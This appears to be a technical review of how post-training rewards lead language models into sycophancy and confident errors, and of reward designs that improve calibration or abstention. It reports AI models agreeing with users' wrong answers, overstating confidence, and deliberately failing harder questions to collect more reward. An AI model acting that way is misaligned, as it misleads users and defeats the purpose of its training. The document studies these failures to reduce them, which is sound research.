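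The researchers tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

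The answers in the scoring test came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, whereas the theorem concerns the answers a model would give without such instructions. Given this difference, it is reassuring that the scores predicted the behaviour of a different model. On most of the questions the rewards favoured the correction, which is evidence against the view that they always favour agreement.

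### Why token probabilities rise

A reward model scores only text, but training can still raise token probabilities, because it moves probability toward whichever answer scores higher.

Pretraining and SFT work differently. They minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y)$ over the training answers. In the earlier example, where the correct answer is Lyon in 60% of similar cases and Geneva in the rest, the loss for a model that gives Lyon probability $q$ is

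$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.6$. Xie and colleagues point out that this is maximum likelihood estimation, which matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data. When the data represent the questions that users will ask, the result is a calibrated model. Reward maximisation has no such target.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how far apart the two can end up. Each row starts from a calibrated model that gives Lyon 60%:

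| Training | Final probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 60% |
| Reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, penalty weight 0.1 | 92% |
| RLHF or DPO, raters choose Lyon in 60% of comparisons, penalty weight 0.1 | 99% |
| Reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, no penalty | Approaches 100% |

In every row, Lyon is right only 60% of the time. The raters in the third row always choose the correct city, so they choose Lyon in 60% of comparisons, yet the model ends up answering Lyon 99% of the time. At that rate, ten new samples would all be Lyon about nine times out of ten, so sharpening also predicts that the answer will persist under repeated sampling.

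Xie and colleagues go further and argue that repeated updates eventually push even slightly better answers toward certainty. They overlook the drift penalty, which puts a finite limit on this push. Their experiment only partly supports the contrast with SFT, because GRPO and DPO also lowered calibration error, though far less than SFT did.

### A pressure that never reaches zero

Huang and colleagues derived a stronger conclusion for DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer, meaning how much more training has raised the log-probability of one than of the other. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its derivative is

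$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Their theorem concerns facts the starting model doesn't know, where it gives the two answers about the same low probability. They argue that training then drives the margin to infinity and the entropy of the first token to zero, so the model becomes certain of a name it has no grounds for.

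The derivative is correct, but its magnitude shrinks quickly as the margin grows. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it is about 75 times smaller at a margin of 50 than at zero. The effect is also not specific to unknown facts, because the starting model's probabilities don't change the derivative's sign. SFT on a single fixed answer also keeps pushing up that answer's probability, since $-\log \pi(y)$ falls until the probability reaches 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that SFT does less harm because people phrase things in many ways, so no one continuation is favoured every time.

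Mixed labels have a similar effect on DPO. Suppose a share $s$ of raters prefers the first answer and the rest prefer the second. The average loss is

$$-s\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = s$, so the best margin is

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The optimum can be badly calibrated even though the margin is now finite. At $s = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is about 4.05, which multiplies the odds by 58 and produces the 99% in the third row of the table.

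Preference datasets rarely contain the same pair twice with opposite labels. A model therefore gets mixed labels if it treats similar pairs as one case, but fixed labels if it memorises each pair separately. Repeated passes over a small dataset encourage memorising, which fits the experiment on Mistral-7B, where confident errors barely changed after one pass over 3,000 pairs and rose sharply by the eighth. But a larger gap between the two leading first tokens doesn't always bring more confident errors. Between the eighth and tenth passes, the gap kept growing, from 4.38 to 4.51, while confident errors fell from 2,409 to 2,137.

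A weak step in the proof could explain some of this. The proof infers the gap between the two most likely first tokens from the margin between two answers in the training data, but these are different quantities. Training can widen the margin by making the rejected answer even less likely, without making the preferred one likely. The two answers might also share a first token. The theorem covers only the pairs used in training, and it does not establish whether the preferred answer is wrong or whether the effect spreads to other questions.

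Qwen3-8B is the clearest exception. When Huang and colleagues trained it with DPO, the gap between its leading tokens stayed near 2.2, and capping the margin made no real difference. They attribute this to the model's high initial entropy. Yet the proof assumes high entropy for unknown facts, so by their own account Qwen3-8B should have been especially vulnerable. One short run without growth does not refute a result about unlimited training, but if the result is compatible with that run, it predicts little about training of ordinary length. The released version of Qwen3-8B also showed the largest relative rise in confident errors of the five models, so something other than this mechanism may have caused much of its overconfidence.

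### Human preferences and scale

| Argument | Does it need human preferences? | What it predicts about scale |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for abstaining | No, any all-or-nothing score will do | Guessing pays at every size |
| Missed errors | No, any judge that misses errors will do | Depends on whether errors become harder to spot as they become rarer |
| Partial view of events | No, but it needs a judge who compares incomplete records | Nothing directly |
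| Amplification | No, it applies to any reward | Less effect where the starting model is already nearly certain |
| Origin of the sycophancy gap | It needs comparisons that favour agreement, usually human ones | Nothing |
| Sharpening | No, it applies to any reward | Nothing |
| DPO margin | It needs preferred and rejected answers, from any source | Nothing |

Human preferences mainly affect what the reward favours, such as agreement or an assertive tone. The mathematics of training is the same whether the reward comes from a human rater, a reward model or a set of unit tests. This is consistent with the finding that Tülu 3's confident errors increased during RLVR, which used no human preferences.

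The arguments that bear on scale point in opposite directions. As models gain knowledge, fewer questions leave them undecided between a true and a false answer, so a biased reward has fewer chances to favour the false one. But as they get better at writing plausible answers, their remaining errors become harder to catch. The mathematics does not establish which effect is stronger. Lang and colleagues expect judges to see a smaller part of what models do as tasks become more complex, but this is a forecast about how people will use models, not a consequence of their theorem.

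Huang and colleagues claim that sharpening works the same way regardless of parameter count. Their evidence is that on PopQA, post-training increased confident errors 11.7-fold in Qwen3-8B (to 680) and 11.3-fold in Qwen3-14B (to 812). These similar increases are consistent with a mechanism that does not depend on size, but they come from only two models, adjacent in size. The figures also imply that the 8B base model made about 58 confident errors on PopQA alone, more than the 50 that the paper reports for it on PopQA and TriviaQA combined.

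## Experiments that change the reward

If a reward produces confident errors, changing it while keeping the rest of training the same should change how common or how confident those errors are. Researchers have changed rewards both to increase and to reduce such errors. They can make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right much more closely, with little loss of accuracy. They can also get a model to give fewer wrong answers, but it usually gives fewer right ones too.

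### Rewarding agreement and certainty

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B's calibration worse by training it with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The model scored 1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it. Words that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more. Rewarding agreement is the reverse of the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose.

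The two controls were the starting model and a copy of it fine-tuned on 3,000 correct trivia answers. All three versions answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five subjects. Confidence was the probability each version gave to the letter it chose.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
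| GRPO for agreement and certainty | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The differences were small and could easily be chance (p = 0.38 against the starting model and 0.41 against the SFT version).

Sahoo suggests that the null result arose because the training was too short and the model resisted it. Before training, Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The way confidence was measured may explain the result as much. Training rewarded certain-sounding words, but the test recorded the probability of a letter before the model had written anything. A model could learn to write "certainly" without changing that probability. The result is therefore weak evidence about how certain the model's answers sounded, but it does suggest that briefly rewarding assertive wording need not raise token probabilities.

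### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues, who had found that reward models favour high confidence scores even on bad answers, tested two ways to remove this bias. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on answers with random high or low scores attached. For each pair of answers it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

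The reward model learns to favour high confidence on the preferred answer $y_w$ and low confidence on the rejected answer $y_l$.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

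$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the average is 0.5. An answer worth 1 earns 1.4 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.6 if it states 10%. An answer worth 0 earns −0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.4 at 10%.

To isolate the effect of the reward, Leng and colleagues also ran ordinary PPO on the same prompts, a quarter of which asked for a confidence score where the prompt had a single turn. These are averages over six benchmarks, calculated from their results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

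| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The last three rows have similar accuracy, so the differences in ECE come mostly from the models' stated confidence. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can teach a language model to overstate its confidence. The second row gives less support to the case against RLHF. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but here PPO without requests for confidence slightly lowered the average ECE.

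Both methods helped more with the overall level of confidence than with telling right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC stayed close to 0.5. On grade-school maths, the PPO-C model was right 10% of the time and had an ECE of 0.80, which implies an average stated confidence of about 91%.

Neither method needs an answer key, so developers can add either one to ordinary preference training. Leng and colleagues also made a version for DPO. But in both methods, a "good" answer is one that raters prefer or the reward model scores highly. If a persuasive error meets that standard, both methods will encourage the model to be confident in it.

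### A reward for honest percentages

PPO-C also gives the model a reason to exaggerate. When an answer is likely to score above average, the expected reward keeps rising until the stated confidence reaches 100%. A scoring rule from weather forecasting, the Brier score, avoids this by penalising the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with a reward for correctness:

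$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Suppose that "Lyon" has a 60% chance of being right. The average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
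| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.21 |

With the first reward, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward, so nothing discourages it from saying 99%. With the second, it gets the highest average reward by saying 60%. If the model honestly states its chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. "Lyon" therefore earns 0.36 and "Geneva", with a 40% chance, earns 0.16, so the model still does best by giving its most likely answer.

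The result depends on a reliable check of correctness. If raters approve every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has a 76% chance of approval, and a Brier score based on approval would train the model to state 76% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the models on similar questions and on six other benchmarks.

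| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks even though accuracy there barely changed. RLCR nearly halved the base model's calibration error on those tasks, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still high.

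Most of the improvement came from the reward, rather than from the RLCR model's instructions to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Adding this analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

RLCR did not reduce mistakes. The model was wrong 37.9% of the time on the trained task, against 37.0% with the ordinary reward. But its stated confidence helped identify those mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.50.

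### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A calibration reward can lower accuracy if it outweighs the reward for being right. With the Brier score alone, a well-calibrated 60% confidence in "Lyon" earns −0.24 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training can produce such answers. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

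Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the point for correctness had subtler effects. The average reward for honest confidence becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so the model earns more reward by deliberately failing its harder questions. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy on one set of reading questions with missing paragraphs fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one maths dataset and barely changed on another. The trained models sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

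Tan and colleagues then compared rewards that give no credit for failure but differ in how they treat overconfidence. The least strict rewards correctness alone, and the strictest gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence loses 1.40 under the strictest rule and 0.81 under the Brier rule.

Stricter rewards generally produced less overconfident models. The pattern held for three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, except in one maths experiment where many answers had the wrong format. This graded response is stronger evidence that the reward caused the change than a single before-and-after comparison would be. But on one maths dataset, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on easy questions was only 33.1% with the strictest reward, compared with 53.1% with the correctness-only reward.

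### Separating the answer from its confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that even a well-designed combined reward can slow learning. In an overconfident model, updates that improve accuracy also tend to raise confidence, while updates that improve calibration lower it. This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible result of training rather than how training reaches it.

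The DCPO method makes the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the text before the marker, and the reward for calibration applies only to the text after it. The target for the stated confidence combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question.

They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The table shows results for AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, and averages over five benchmarks that include it:

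| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, AIME | ECE, AIME | Accuracy, average | ECE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 40.0% | 0.515 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's loss on AIME amounts to only about two of the competition's 30 problems. On average, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO. The gap was 3.9 points when the GRPO model did not have to state its confidence. Separating the updates does seem to help, because without it DCPO had an accuracy of 57.3% and an ECE of 0.258.

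However, DCPO's calibration reward does not fully encourage a model to state its confidence honestly, because it penalises the absolute gap between stated confidence and the target rather than the squared gap. Suppose a model is right on 60% of attempts but can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, and the model would earn the most reward by always stating 80%.

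### Confidence values that models rarely try

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already produces. Yaldiz and colleagues made this point about token probabilities, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same problem with stated confidence. They sampled ten responses per maths question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high stated confidence.

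If a model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the average over all values. A value that the model states 1% of the time therefore gets a fiftieth of the push that it would get if the model stated it half the time, for the same advantage in reward. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Between an easier and a harder maths benchmark, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

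Their solution, CalibSFT, widens the range of stated confidence with SFT before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones. They also include each target value equally often, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%.

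| Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT improved both measures for all five calibration methods the researchers tried, including DCPO, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points in maths and 1.5 outside maths. Xie and colleagues had also repaired calibration with SFT, but they applied it after reinforcement learning. The same reward produced quite different confidence depending on where the model started, so the reward is only part of the explanation.

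### Rewarding abstention

A calibrated model might answer "Lyon, 60%", which is more honest than "Lyon" but still gives the wrong city. To make wrong answers rarer, the reward has to make abstaining worthwhile. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

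The comparison model got −1 for anything except a right answer. GRPO trains a model by comparing several responses to the same question. Under this two-way reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The three-way reward gives "I don't know" a higher score than a wrong answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set's benchmark and three others. They also included an RLHF baseline. These are averages when the models had no access to documents:

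| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Per hundred questions, models trained with the three-way reward gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones than models trained with the two-way reward. When the models could use retrieved documents, the three-way reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. RLHF had a less consistent effect. The RLHF model gave more wrong answers than the starting model on average, but fewer on the benchmark that matched the training questions (35.3% against 44.5%).

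Rewarding abstention can easily go too far. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, the model with documents gave 3.6 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions on that benchmark, but also 6.1 fewer right ones. An SFT method that taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it always failed had a worse side effect. The model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems, most of which the original model got right. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7% of them.

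*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can make a model abstain too much early in training, and that the model doesn't recover. At that stage, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always gets the higher reward. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the model's other responses to the same question. The adjusted reward had a modest advantage, beating the fixed one on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy.

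### Limiting the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues changed DPO itself. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Their bounded version stops rewarding it beyond a ceiling $M$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M)\big), \qquad M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|\mathcal V|}$$

$\Delta$ is the margin, $H$ is the starting model's entropy, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The less certain the starting model is, the lower the ceiling. They trained the tuned Mistral-7B with both versions and counted wrong answers with a token probability of at least 95%. The starting model had given 1,615 such answers.

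| Passes through the data | Ordinary DPO | Bounded DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, ordinary → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% → 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% → 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% → 47.6% |

The 35.3% reduction is relative to a model that eight passes of ordinary DPO had made much worse. Compared with the starting model, bounded DPO removed only 56 confident errors, or 3.5%. It mostly prevented the damage from ordinary DPO, which was small after a single pass, and left the existing overconfidence in place.

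Bounded DPO did not fix calibration either. Its ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, with accuracy unchanged, so the model's average confidence must have kept rising. Fewer wrong answers had confidence above 95%, but the model became more overconfident overall.

### Fixes after training

Changing the reward would matter less if users or developers could remove confident errors afterwards. Huang and colleagues tried five ways to do this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which made 324 confident errors on 4,422 questions.

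| Method | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Taking the most common of ten answers | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrasting the predictions of different layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Rejecting answers with high entropy | 4.8% | 97.0% |

No method removed more than 27 of the errors. The first two methods kept less than 97% of right answers, although the paper describes all five as keeping at least that share. On Llama 3.1, self-review kept only 1.9%. These poor results are consistent with the earlier finding that the model often gives the same wrong name when it answers again.

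### Large and deployed models

None of the models in this section's tables has more than 8 billion parameters, and none is a commercial system. Larger models may benefit more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in the larger models it tested. But no experiment here shows that the same reward would work in models as large as those that leading companies release.

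Most of the successful methods also rely on questions with known answers, so they are modifications of RLVR. Only bounded DPO and the methods of Leng and colleagues work with ordinary preference data.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers, but also slightly fewer right ones. A three-way reward produces a similar change, though the cause of the difference between these two models is not public.
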